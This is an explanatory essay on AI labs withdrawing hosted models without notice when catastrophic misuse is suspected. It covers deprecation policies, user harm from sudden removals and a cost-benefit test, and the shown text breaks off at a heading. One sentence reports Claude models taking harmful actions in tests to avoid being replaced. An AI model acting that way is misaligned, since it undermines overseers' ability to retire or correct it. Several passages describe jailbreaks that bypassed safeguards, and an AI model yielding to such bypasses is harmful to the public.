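# Cutting Off Access to AI Models Without Notice When Catastrophic Risk Is Suspected

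## What notice do AI labs give before withdrawing a model, and what exception do they keep?

AI labs, the companies that develop AI models, mostly keep their models on servers and sell access over the internet. Customers build products and working routines around a particular model, which the lab usually wants to replace after a year or two. Before a planned withdrawal, the lab normally gives customers a notice period of weeks or months. A catastrophic-risk exception lets the lab shorten or skip that period because continued access may enable catastrophic harm, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. The exception matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because they are the most likely to give such help and many businesses depend on them.

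None of the retirement policies that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon publish for developers mentions catastrophe. OpenAI comes closest, promising minimum notice periods "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". The minimum is six months for generally available models, which are finished products that any paying developer may use, and three months for image generators and specialised variants, such as versions tuned for chat, programming or long research tasks. OpenAI may withdraw preview models, which developers can try before the finished version exists, with "much shorter notice, such as 2 weeks", and it advises against building anything business-critical on them.

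In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* page still promised developers "as much notice as reasonably possible" if safety or compliance forced it to retire a model early. By November, that sentence was gone. OpenAI had reorganised the whole page, so the deletion may just be tidying, but the wording is now compatible with giving no notice at all under this exception.

OpenAI's notice periods also depart from its stated minimums in both directions. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI gave three months' notice that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027. Neither model is a preview or resembles the specialised variants that OpenAI gives as examples, so six months seems to have been due. OpenAI gives no reason for the dates, safety or otherwise. GPT-4.5-preview, by contrast, got three months' notice in 2025, when the minimum for a preview is two weeks. OpenAI cites no safety reason for any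 of the retirements it listed from April 2025 to August 2026. The reasons it does give are declining use, better replacements and a simpler catalogue.

### How the other companies compare

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promises less time and states no exception. Its *Model deprecations* page sets a minimum of 60 days' notice for publicly released models. An older version of the page, whose newest entry dates from September 2024, set a minimum of six months. A footnote in that version gave a 60-day period for the Claude 1 family alone, because few customers still used those models. Anthropic later shortened the general minimum to 60 days as well.

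The dates of past retirements fit this reading. Anthropic gave six months' notice for Claude 2 in January 2025 and slightly more for Claude 3 Opus that June. In August 2025 it gave 76 days' notice for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Since then, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 114 days, has had much more than two months. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. This creates pressure to shorten notice periods, because each extra month ties up computers that could run a newer model.

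Much of the access to these models runs through cloud companies, which rent out computing power, resell models from several developers and set their own terms. Of the three large cloud companies, only Microsoft has a general exception in its retirement policy. It reserves the right to an "emergency retirement with shortened notice" if a model has compliance or security issues, but it does not grant extensions. The *Model lifecycle* policy of AWS, Amazon's cloud arm, covers models launched on its Bedrock service since 7 September 2026 and has no general exception. However, it places one OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, under OpenAI's terms, including the exceptions for safety and compliance. Older models on Bedrock fall under AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, which guarantees at least twelve months of availability and six months of notice.

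Google makes the weakest commitment. On its *Gemini deprecations* page, it lists the earliest date each model might be retired and promises "advance notice" of the exact date, but doesn't specify how much. For preview models, the minimum is two weeks. On its separate platform for businesses, Google Cloud announces a model's retirement date once the next stable version is out, and blocks new users a month before that date.

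| Service | Minimum notice | Who is covered | Stated exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | 6 months; 3 months for specialised and image models; e.g. 2 weeks for previews | Developers using the API | Safety or compliance concerns |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Users of publicly released models on platforms that Anthropic operates | None |
| Google Gemini API | No fixed length; 2 weeks for previews | Developers using the API | None |
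| Google Cloud | No fixed length | Business customers | None |
| Microsoft Foundry | 60 days; 30 days for previews | Subscription owners with active deployments | Compliance or security issues |
| AWS Bedrock, newer models | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model | Bedrock customers | Only for GPT-6.1 Sol, on OpenAI's terms |
| AWS Bedrock, older models | 6 months | Bedrock customers | None |

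A company whose retirement policy states no exception, shown by an empty last column, may still keep one in its contracts. Companies can also give less notice than their published minimum without a stated exception. For example, AWS gave notice on 10 October 2026 that it would withdraw Claude 3 Haiku in Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore on 13 November, about five weeks later. Customers in most other regions had lost the model in September, after a full six months' notice.

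Each seller sets its own retirement dates, so the same model can be withdrawn at different times. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms on 30 November 2026, while AWS keeps it running until 8 April 2027. In a routine retirement, the later date helps customers who need more time. In an emergency, a lab that judged a model dangerous and closed only its own service would leave the model on sale elsewhere, so it would need its resellers to act just as quickly. The clause for GPT-6.1 Sol partly addresses this problem because its exception applies wherever the model is sold.

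### Developers and app users

The notice periods in the table apply to the application programming interface (API), through which a customer's software sends requests directly to a model. An API customer names the exact version it wants, tests its product against that version and can plan a move to the next one. In a consumer chat app, the AI company decides which model answers, and the app may keep its name and appearance when the model changes.

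Promises to app users are often weaker. In its general consumer terms for the European Union, Google (2024) promises "reasonable advance notice" by email, with no set number of days, if it stops offering a service or changes it to the user's disadvantage. Because the promise applies to services, it is doubtful that it would help someone whose app continues with a different model. The exception is also wide, covering urgent situations such as preventing abuse or harm, responding to legal requirements, and fixing security or operability problems. The terms for users outside the EU (Google, 2024) list preventing abuse but omit "or harm", which probably matters little in practice because both lists only give examples of urgent situations.

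Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through its own API, but tells customers of cloud platforms to look up the retirement date for their platform themselves. Anthropic's policy does not guarantee notice to people who use another company's product built on Claude, so they depend on that company to tell them.

### Ways of ending or limiting access

A lab withdraws a model when it ends all outside access to a model that was in use. Retirement is a planned, permanent withdrawal, while suspension is a temporary one that the lab may reverse. A restriction is milder, because the model stays available while the lab limits who may use it, how much, or for what. For example, Google sells a version of its Gemini 4 Neon model for defensive cybersecurity work, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* state that customers need approval through the Fairwind Program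 before they can use it.

A lab can also refuse to release a model. The public may lose a great deal if the model would have been useful, but nobody has written software around it, trained staff on it or dropped an alternative in its favour. Retirement, suspension and restriction after release can each upset arrangements people made because the model was available. Google's approval scheme took nothing away, since the cyber version of Neon was never open to all. A lab that imposed such a scheme on a model already in general use would disrupt thousands of existing arrangements at once.

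OpenAI's and Microsoft's exception clauses are poorly suited to a suspected catastrophic risk because they shorten the notice for retirement, which is permanent. A lab that only suspects such a risk would more naturally suspend the model while it investigates, and the retirement policies don't specify how much warning a suspension requires. Suspension clauses appear instead in service contracts, such as the "Generative AI Safety and Abuse" clause that Google Cloud added to its terms in October 2024. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on a government's order. It now lists both models as active, with retirement no sooner than 9 June 2027. Under Anthropic's policy, the suspension was not a retirement, so the promise of 60 days' notice did not apply.

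### What a lab can switch off

A model consists of its weights, a large file of numbers produced by training. To answer a request, a computer loads the weights and runs the text of the request through them. When the model is hosted, the weights stay on servers that the lab or a cloud company controls, and the customer only sends requests and receives answers. Each request names a model, and the server either passes the request to that model or rejects it. To withdraw the model, the operator sets the server to reject those requests, which it can do without changing or notifying the customer's software. The software's next request then fails with an error, which is "404 not found" from Anthropic's API and "410 Gone" from Microsoft's.

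When a model on a standard deployment retires, Microsoft can redirect requests to a replacement instead of letting them fail. The customer's product then keeps running, but on a model the customer may never have tested. Microsoft does not redirect customers who have reserved dedicated capacity, so they must switch models themselves. An operator can also switch a model off for only some accounts or regions, so the same mechanism can restrict access to a model as well as withdraw it.

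Retiring a model does not destroy it. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models for the long term and hopes to make old models available again some day. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity that lets a developer keep using a model past its shutdown date, and AWS allows private arrangements between a customer and the model's developer. Because the model still exists, a mistaken suspension is technically easy to undo. But a retired model may still be in use, so a lab acting on a catastrophic risk would have to end the private arrangements along with the public service.

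Some developers, including Meta with its Llama models and Google with Gemma, let anyone download a model's weights. People who have a copy can run the model on their own computers without sending requests to the developer's servers, so the developer cannot cut off their access. It can take down the download page and ask hosting companies to stop offering the model, but it cannot remove the copies others have already made or stop them from making more. AWS stopped hosting Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in its American regions on 7 July 2026, and requests to that service now fail, but downloaded copies still work. Ending the hosting of a very large model still has some effect because few people own machines that can run it, though a determined group with money could rent them.

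Notice periods and their exceptions therefore apply only to hosted models. If a catastrophic risk is discovered in a model with published weights, the lab will already have made its main decision when it released the weights.

### What the exception clauses leave unsaid

For hosted models the technical power is nearly complete, and OpenAI's and Microsoft's clauses put few words around its use:

- The size of the risk. "Safety" and "security issues" could refer to mass casualties or to a modest flaw in a filter, and "compliance" could mean a dispute over data protection. Nothing in the wording reserves the exception for grave cases.
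- The evidence. Neither company states whether a suspicion is enough, or whether someone must first reproduce the dangerous behaviour or consult an outside expert.
- The decision-maker. OpenAI's clause applies when concerns "require" speed, without identifying who decides that they do. Microsoft reserves the right to itself as a company.
- The duration. Both clauses concern permanent retirement, so they contain no date for a review and no conditions for restoring access if the alarm proves false.
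- The remedy. Neither clause provides for a refund, help with moving to a fallback (the older model, other system or human procedure that takes over) or an explanation afterwards. Microsoft refers customers to its general Azure terms for details.

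## What do users lose when a model disappears without warning?

When a lab withdraws a model, users lose whatever it did for them. Much of that loss would follow even with a year's notice, so it is an argument against withdrawing models at all. Only the extra harm people suffer because they had no time to prepare counts against a catastrophic-risk exception to giving notice. The size of that harm depends on how they relied on the model. Some have built a business on it, some need it for a service that keeps them safe, and some have become attached to the model itself.

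### Businesses and developers

Companies can rarely switch to a replacement model without other changes, even if it is more capable. Developers discover by trial and error which prompts (written instructions) make a model answer in the right format and refuse the right requests, and prompts that work for one model may fail with another. An insurer, for example, might use a model to sort claims letters and pass the results to a payment system. If the new model words its answers differently, the payment system may be unable to read them. If it labels slightly more letters as urgent, staff receive a different queue with no visible error. The insurer has to rewrite its prompts, rerun its test cases and look for new kinds of error. In medicine, finance and other regulated fields, someone may have approved the product with the old model inside, and changing the model can reopen the approval. Notice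 lets a company do this work while the old model still runs, rather than while the product is down.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts on X about OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025. In about 13% of the posts, users said they depended on the model for work. Users described learning its quirks and building routines around its output, and one creative professional called losing it "without prior notice" a "huge blow to business". These posts show that removing a model without warning can disrupt users' work, but they don't measure how much users lose.

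Neither Lai nor OpenAI says how much time or money switching models takes, and published measurements are hard to find. The extensions OpenAI grants are indirect evidence. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task, for seven weeks after it was removed from ordinary chats. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes temporary access for workplaces whose routines depend on an older model. Together with notice periods of two to six months, these extensions suggest that sellers expect a switch to take weeks or months. The inference is loose, since sellers also set these periods to suit their own capacity needs.

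In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, the independent researcher Wu (2026) reviews older work on how software companies should withdraw an API. The usual advice is to mark the old version as outdated, warn developers, point them to an alternative and only then remove it. This requires the old version to keep working throughout the warning period, which a lab cannot allow if it thinks the model is dangerous.

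Even a planned retirement can leave developers without an equivalent model. On 17 February 2026, OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest, the GPT-4o version used in ChatGPT, from its API. Wu notes that the newest dated version of GPT-4o still on sale was from November 2024. Developers who had built on the model's later behaviour therefore had no exact replacement.

### People whose safety depends on a service

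People can be hurt when a model that does urgent work disappears and nobody is ready to do that work by hand. Suppose a hospital uses a model to rank patients' messages by urgency. After a year, fewer nurses read messages, and those who still do are out of practice. If the lab switches the model off overnight, a message describing a stroke waits in the same pile as requests for repeat prescriptions. An automatic switch to an untested model could be worse, because the queue would look normal even if the ranking were wrong. A security team that uses a model to find and repair software flaws faces a similar problem, since attackers can keep exploiting flaws while the team looks for another tool.

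If an outage can kill people, a lab has to weigh those deaths against the ones it hopes to prevent. If users lost only money and convenience, even a modest chance of preventing mass deaths would nearly always justify withdrawing the model. Suppose a lab puts the chance of someone using its model to kill 100,000 people during the notice period at one in 10,000. Keeping the model on would then cause ten deaths on average, so an outage likely to kill more than ten people would be worse, even if switching off removed the risk completely. If the misuse could kill millions, the same odds would favour switching off unless the outage were itself a disaster.

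It is hard to find recorded cases of people being harmed because a general-purpose model was withdrawn, so the hospital case rests on reasoning about how such services work. The closest published discussion is about mental health. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* treats distress after the sudden loss of a digital support service as an expected response and partly as a consumer protection issue. It limits the more extreme risk to rare cases, such as people with a delusional attachment to a chatbot. Notice would give a clinician or relative time to arrange other support for these users, whom a lab usually can't identify.

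### OpenAI's two removals of GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed it for most users. After protests, OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, and restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) said some of these subscribers had needed more time to move uses such as creative work to another model, and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

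On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. The figure leaves out people who chose GPT-4o less than daily. If it counts free users, who could not choose the model, the share among paying subscribers was higher. GPT-4o remained available through the paid API, so people with some technical skill could still use it.

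In Lai's sample, attachment was a more common theme than work. About 27% of the posts described GPT-4o as a companion or expressed a similar bond, and 6% expressed both attachment and dependence for work. One user, who called the model Hugh, wrote, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye". Lai also found that posts explicitly mentioning a loss of choice were about twice as likely as the rest to mention rights (31% against 15%), but not clearly more likely to express grief. This suggests that the way a model is removed causes much of the anger, while the grief comes from the loss itself. If so, notice would reduce the anger more than the grief. However, the posts came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their feelings for an audience.

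Wu collected a much larger set of 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o, written by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 46% asked OpenAI to explain itself or accept responsibility, 42% asked for continued access, 12% asked for fair transition arrangements, and 1% asked for compensation or another concrete remedy. People who use a hashtag calling for a model to stay are not a representative sample of its users. Wu used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts and has not finished checking its accuracy. The checks so far cover the reasons users gave but not their demands.

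Users had no warning of the first removal and two weeks' notice of the second, the February retirement. Wu found that posting peaked around the second, which suggests that lack of warning was not the main grievance. The comparison is rough because the first removal lasted about a day, the second was permanent, and users had an organised campaign by February. Still, two weeks' notice plainly did not satisfy those who wanted to keep the model.

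### Replika, Soulmate and other companion apps

Researchers have studied abrupt change most closely in companion apps, which are designed for friendship or romance. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika, one of the largest, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Its owner, Luka, responded by removing erotic role-play for all users worldwide, without alerting them. Companions that had taken part the day before now changed the subject. Users did not know why their companions had changed or how long it would last.

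*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,072 Reddit posts from the weeks before the update with 9,721 from the weeks after it. Negative posts rose from an average of 23 a day to 141, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. Moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. The researchers also examined the same weeks of 2022 and another Replika update, to check for a seasonal pattern or a general reaction to updates. Neither showed a similar rise in negative posts.

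The researchers acknowledge that these data cannot establish cause. Posting roughly quadrupled after the change, so different people may have been writing. The share of distressed posts can rise without anyone's mental health worsening if upset users post more and contented ones stay silent. However, of 100 posts that the researchers reviewed by hand for signs of serious problems such as depression, 34 explicitly mentioned a mental health struggle, and 32 of those attributed it to changes in Replika.

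In an experiment, the same team asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update and randomly assigned them to different versions of it. Users who imagined that their companion had turned cold rated their mourning at 51 on a 100-point scale, compared with 8 for users who imagined no change. When the imagined company also offered a way back to the old companion, the rating for the cold version fell to 39. Random assignment makes it clear that the described change caused the difference in ratings, but the experiment doesn't show how people would feel weeks after a real change.

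Users of the Soulmate app had about a week's warning before it closed in September 2023, according to Al-Sibai, in *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down*. Jaime Banks, who studies relationships between people and machines, collected written answers from 58 users in the days around the shutdown. Most described the loss as a death, either literally or metaphorically. Most also coped by recording their companion's personality so that they could recreate it on another platform. The warning did not prevent grief, but it gave them time to do this. The study shows what such a loss can be like, but with 58 volunteers and no comparison group, it can't show how common or lasting the reaction is.

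In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) looked for a general pattern across 30 disruptions on 19 platforms. They tracked the language of related Reddit communities before and after each event, using other data series to account for wider trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately. The response tended to be worse when the change disrupted the relationship more and when the company gave little help with the transition. They also scored how badly each company had communicated, but did not single this out in their summary of the findings. Except where users had lost their companion altogether, they included an event only if it had provoked a documented negative reaction. That selection makes a finding of distress more likely, and trends in a community cannot show what happened to any one person.

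Little of this research separates the effect of suddenness from that of the loss itself, because few studies compare similar losses with and without warning. One exception is an experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited by Do and colleagues, in which telling people beforehand that an immersive AI interaction would end reduced their feelings of loss compared with ending it abruptly, especially among those who were more attached. In *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies of companions that changed or disappeared, and concluded only that such events "may be linked" to effects resembling a break-up or a grief that society does not recognise.

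Users probably become more attached to companion apps than to most other AI products. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that Replika's change provoked stronger signs of loss than OpenAI's switch to GPT-5. Most customers of a frontier model use it for things other than companionship, so the Replika figures are a poor guide to the average harm from suspending one, but they do suggest that a small minority may suffer badly.

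### What a lab owes to people who relied on it

According to the argument from reliance, a lab wrongs people if it encourages them to count on a model, they reasonably do so, and it then removes the model without regard for what they lose. Whether the argument applies therefore depends on what the lab told users and what it sold them. Someone who builds a business on a preview model after reading a warning not to do so has knowingly taken the risk, so their reliance alone doesn't show that the lab wronged them.

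Replika gave its users strong grounds to expect continuity. It advertised a companion "always here to listen and talk", let subscribers choose a partner or spouse as the relationship type, and sold lifetime subscriptions for about $300. Anthropic, by contrast, tells users in *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* that most models have been scheduled for retirement about a year after release, and advises them to keep this in mind when relating to a model. A Claude user who has read that page can hardly expect permanence, but can expect the 60 days' notice that Anthropic promises. OpenAI falls between the two. It sold ChatGPT as a general assistant, but it restored GPT-4o at users' request and, when announcing the model's final retirement, promised to "always be clear about what's changing and when".

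OpenAI can fairly defend its first removal of GPT-4o by saying that it never asked anyone to treat the model as a friend, and that a company does not acquire duties merely because people become attached to its product. This defence is weaker for the second removal, because by then OpenAI had seen the reaction and had continued to sell access to the model for another six months. Lai argues that companies that deliberately cultivate companion-like personas take on obligations about how the relationship ends.

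Attachment can also count against keeping a model. OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering, and later presented reduced unhealthy emotional reliance as an advantage of GPT-5. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts one researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If attachment gave users a right to a model, labs would find it hardest to withdraw the models that create the most dependence. But a company that helped create that dependence has more reason to help users cope when it withdraws the model.

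Most users have a claim to fair warning and help in moving to another model, but not to the model itself. A right to the model would let each group of loyal users block a retirement, and other customers would pay to keep old models running. Buyers of a lifetime subscription have a better case for continued service or a refund. Many #keep4o users plainly want more than warning and help, but that alone does not mean OpenAI owes it to them. Researchers mostly propose forms of warning and help. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) recommends gradual changes, clear schedules and a short period in which the old and new models run side by side.

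A lab that suspects a catastrophic risk does not owe users advance warning, at least while waiting would be dangerous. No customer can reasonably read a promise of 60 days' notice as a promise to keep serving a model that may help someone kill thousands of people. The lab has less excuse for not helping users, because most help does not require the dangerous model to be running. It can let users export their conversations after the shutdown, explain what happened and direct them to a fallback. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* describes some help of this kind, including the transfer of past conversations to newer models and crisis support for people who take the change badly. *["Death" of a Chatbot]* similarly argues that ending a relationship with a companion chatbot is sometimes essential, and that the damage comes from cutting users off without support.

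*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) gives the example of Character.AI, a companion platform that barred users under 18 from open-ended chat in November 2025. The ban was a needed safety measure and came with about a month's notice, but it still distressed some of the young people it was meant to protect.

When new Chinese rules against services that induce emotional dependence took effect on 15 July 2026, Alibaba's Qwen shut down its companion features at once. ByteDance's Doubao ended its own the same day but gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app, Sixth Tone reported. Users doubted that the characters would be the same after the move, but Doubao's approach shows that a company can stop a service immediately and still give people time to save what they made with it.

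Some losses cannot be repaired later. Anthropic advises users to compare old and new models side by side before a retirement, but nobody can do this once the old model is off. A business may have saved enough past answers to test a substitute against them, but it cannot ask the old model anything new. A person who wanted to say goodbye cannot do so either, unless the lab brings the model back.

### What preserved weights can restore

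Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's reasons include the loss to users when a model they value is retired, the needs of researchers, and the possibility that models have interests of their own. It also reports that in test scenarios some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid being replaced.

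Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights does not include keeping the models available to users. Storing the weights is cheap, but Anthropic says the cost and complexity of serving models to the public grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. It hopes to bring old models back but has not promised users access to them. Preserving the weights therefore does not help users in the short term when a model disappears.

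Preserving the weights matters more for the lab's own decision, because it lets the lab reverse a suspension if its suspicion proves false. But restoring the model does not undo what users lost in the meantime. A company that has spent two months moving to another model will not recover the money it spent on the move, and may not return. Luka let existing Replika users go back to their original companions after seven weeks. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people who could revert still reported more mourning than those whose companion had never changed (39 against 16). If the suspicion proves correct, the lab may never be able to offer the model to the public again, even if it has kept the weights.

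## When would giving notice make the harm worse?

A notice period keeps a model running so that customers can prepare, but it also lets misusers carry on. This hardly matters in an ordinary retirement. If the lab suspects that the model could help cause a catastrophe, however, notice can add to the harm, because the danger lasts until the shutdown date and the announcement may reveal that a weakness exists or prompt misusers to hurry.

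### Danger during the notice period

Labs give their models safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters on requests and answers. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. If a jailbreak yields working instructions for making a pathogen, giving 60 days' notice before cutting off access leaves everyone who knows the technique that much longer to use it.

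The lab can't take back an answer its model has given. If someone has obtained a pathogen design, the lab can close their account but can't recall the copies they have sent to others. An attack may come months after the model helped with it. Switching the model off prevents only further help, so a delay of a few days can matter even when no attack seems close.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes how labs could respond when a model already in use turns out to be dangerous. In one hypothetical case, a company's filters hold for six months until another company's model leaks. Users of the leaked model devise attacks on the filters faster than the company can repair them, and the company's model starts giving out dangerous information, including a process for making rabies airborne. The company considers keeping approved customers connected but decides that attackers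 could break into their accounts, so it removes all access at once. Notice would be most harmful here, because the technique works, is spreading and has no fix. If only one identifiable person had the technique, closing that person's account might be enough.

### How an announcement can increase misuse

Announcing a shutdown date gives someone who has been slowly gathering harmful instructions a reason to finish before access ends. If the lab explains that it has found a weakness, people who had never looked for one learn that it exists and how long they have to find it. A lab could avoid much of this by announcing an ordinary retirement without giving a reason. Labs retire models so often that attackers would learn little from the notice, although an unusually early date might make them curious.

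Attacks on ordinary software can rise steeply once a flaw becomes public. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) used records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security products to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before the public knew of them. After disclosure, the volume of attacks on these flaws rose by a factor of up to 100,000. In a wider set of flaws disclosed between 2008 and 2011, exploits for 42% appeared within 30 days.

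These figures support the worry about announcements but can't measure the risk for AI models. A software disclosure usually identifies the faulty program and often describes the flaw, which remains on each computer until its owner installs the fix. A lab announcing a withdrawal can reveal much less, and it can shut off a hosted model for everyone at once.

Attackers also wait for publicity less than they used to. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the average time from the release of a patch to the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, puts it at about minus seven days for 2025, meaning that attacks typically began a week before the patch came out. An announcement adds less danger if attackers already know about the weakness, but the notice period is then more dangerous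 even without the announcement, so this is hardly an argument for giving notice.

A sudden shutdown can also alert attackers. O'Brien and colleagues note that security teams sometimes leave an intruder undisturbed to learn who it is and how to keep them out. A lab that switches off its model gives up that chance, and the attackers may try the same technique on other companies' models. The lab therefore has reason to warn those companies privately when it shuts off access.

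### A test for skipping notice

A lab can compare the harm it expects during the notice period with the disruption that notice would save. It should skip notice if:

p × q × H × n × (1 + a) × m > D

- p is the chance that the report of danger is right.
- q is the chance, on each day the model stays available, that someone uses it to bring about a catastrophe, if the report is right.
- H is the loss from that catastrophe.
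- n is the number of days of notice.
- a is the rise in misuse caused by the announcement, so a = 1 means that misuse doubles.
- m is the share of the risk that other available models could not supply.
- D is the disruption that notice would save.

Multiplying the first three terms gives the expected harm per day, which is the loss weighted by its probability. The other terms adjust that figure for the length of the notice period, the effect of the announcement and the alternatives open to a misuser. The term m reflects marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what other models and tools already allow. Withdrawing the model protects almost nobody if a misuser could quickly get the same help elsewhere.

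D includes only the extra loss from having no warning. If a sudden withdrawal would cost users $50 million and an announced one would cost them $10 million, D is $40 million.

Multiplying the daily chance by the number of days is accurate only when the daily chance is small. At one in 10,000 a day, the chance over 60 days is almost exactly 0.6%. At one in 100 a day, multiplication gives 60%, but the true figure is about 45%.

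### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. A lab receives a report that its model can help people carry out a devastating attack, and puts the chance that the report is right at 5%. If the report is right, the daily chance of catastrophe is one in 10,000, and a catastrophe would cause a loss of $100 billion, equivalent to 10,000 deaths at $10 million per life. The lab normally gives 60 days' notice. It assumes at first that the announcement would not increase misuse (a = 0) and that no other model could give the same help (m = 1).

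The expected harm is $500,000 a day, or $30 million over the notice period. If notice saves users $40 million, the lab should give it. If the announcement would double misuse, the expected harm rises to $60 million and the lab should withdraw the model immediately. But if other models could also create 90% of the risk, m falls to 0.1 and the expected harm falls to $6 million, so the lab should give notice.

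The lab can also shorten the notice period instead of skipping it. The first few days probably save the most, because a hospital can bring in extra staff and a company can switch its most urgent work to a fallback. Suppose the first week saves $20 million and the remaining 53 days save another $20 million. With the original inputs, the first week adds $3.5 million of expected harm, much less than it saves, while the other 53 days add $26.5 million, more than they save. One week of notice is therefore better than 60 days, though 60 days is still better than none.

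### Suspending the model to test the report

So far the lab has had to act on a report that is probably false. If it could test the model in three days, it could suspend access during the test and restore it if the report proved wrong. Suppose the suspension costs users $3 million and the test always gives the right answer. There is a 5% chance that the test confirms the danger and the lab withdraws the model permanently, which costs another $50 million. The expected cost is $3 million plus 5% of $50 million, or $5.5 million.

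The lab could also run the same test without suspending the model. The table compares the options using the original inputs, with a = 0 and m = 1.

| Option | Average disruption | Expected harm from misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent withdrawal after 60 days' notice | $10 million | $30 million | $40 million |
| Immediate permanent withdrawal | $50 million | $0 | $50 million |
| Three-day suspension with a perfect test | $5.5 million | $0 | $5.5 million |
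| The same test with the model still running | $2.5 million | $1.5 million | $4 million |

Most of the saving comes from the test. The suspension costs $3 million and prevents only $1.5 million of expected harm, so on these numbers the lab would do slightly better to leave the model on while it investigates. The two options break even if the lab thinks the report has a 10% chance of being right, or if news of the report has leaked and misuse has doubled, and above that suspension is better. Suspension also gives the lab a reason to hurry. An investigation with the model still running can take weeks, and each day adds another $500,000 of expected harm.

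Real tests make mistakes. If this one misses 20% of real dangers, there is a 1% chance (20% of 5%) that the report is right and the lab restores the model anyway. The suspension and any permanent withdrawal then cost $5 million on average, slightly less than before because the lab is less likely to withdraw the model. Once the model is back, the expected harm is about $100,000 a day. After two months, this adds $6 million, for a total of about $11 million, which is still far less than permanent withdrawal would cost with or without notice. After about 350 days, the total passes the $40 million cost of withdrawing the model with notice.

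A lab that restores a model after an imperfect test should therefore keep testing it. A second test that also misses 20% of dangers would cut the remaining harm to $20,000 a day if its misses were independent of the first test's. Two teams trying similar prompts could easily miss the same dangers.

A safe model can also fail the test. If 10% of safe models fail and every dangerous one does, the lab will permanently withdraw a safe model in 9.5% of cases. This adds $4.75 million to the average cost, and about two-thirds of the models that fail will be safe. When a model fails, the lab would often do better to extend the suspension and test again than to retire it.

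### The inputs are guesses

Nobody can look up the daily chance that a particular model will help cause a catastrophe. If p could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, and q anywhere from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, the expected harm in the example ranges from $600,000 to $1.2 billion, which is wide enough that a lab could justify either decision by choosing its numbers.

The people choosing the numbers also have interests that could bias them. A lab that withdraws its model loses sales and may lose customers to less cautious competitors, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on others. O'Brien and colleagues warn that such pressures may lead labs to set the threshold for action too high. A government is tempted to set it too low, because the public would blame it for a disaster it failed to prevent, while the disruption from a withdrawal would fall on others.

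However, a lab that decides by instinct relies on the same guesses without stating them. Writing them down shows which guess matters most and whether anyone can check it quickly. In the June 2026 suspension, the guess to check was m. The US government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, m was close to zero for the behaviour in the report, and nobody needed a precise estimate of q or H.

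Anthropic had a stake in this result, but the result has some outside support. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the firm's founder, Katie Moussouris, describes reading the report at Anthropic's request. She says Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems but would fix it, and that the researchers then needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Neither account rules out that the technique could unlock something worse. A low m for the examples in a report should reduce alarm, but the lab still has to find out what else the technique can do.

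Because the inputs are so uncertain, the formula is useful mainly when one side is many times larger than the other. When the two are close, running a quick test helps more than refining the estimate.

### A large enough H can justify anything

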